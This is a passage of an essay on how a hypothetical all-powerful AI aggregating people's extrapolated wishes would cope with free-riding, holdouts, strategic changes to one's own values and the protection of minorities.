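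The AI would find the agreement only if it worked out what each person wanted done with all the galaxies, though. If it worked out what each person wanted done with his own galaxy, it would get a million requests for copies. Giving everyone a personal AI that served only its owner wouldn't help either, since those AIs would face the same temptation to free-ride as the people they acted for.

People might also free-ride in other ways. Under a rule that required everyone's agreement, a man who cared nothing for the shared good could refuse to agree until he got something in return. If the AI instead added up everyone's wishes, refusing wouldn't help him, because the AI would use his galaxy for the shared good anyway. But if the AI gave everyone an equal budget of influence, it could still reward selfishness, as in the earlier example of one selfish man among nine altruists. Someone who expected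 this might try to become more selfish before the AI examined his mind. Extrapolation might undo the change, but only if the AI treated his earlier concern for others as part of what he really wanted.

An AI with this much control could also tax everyone without an election, so the voters' self-restraint that Friedman relied on would no longer protect a minority. Yudkowsky's idea that the AI should hesitate when people object would give the minority some protection. But the more weight the AI gave to objections, the more easily a few people could block a deal that nearly everyone else wanted.
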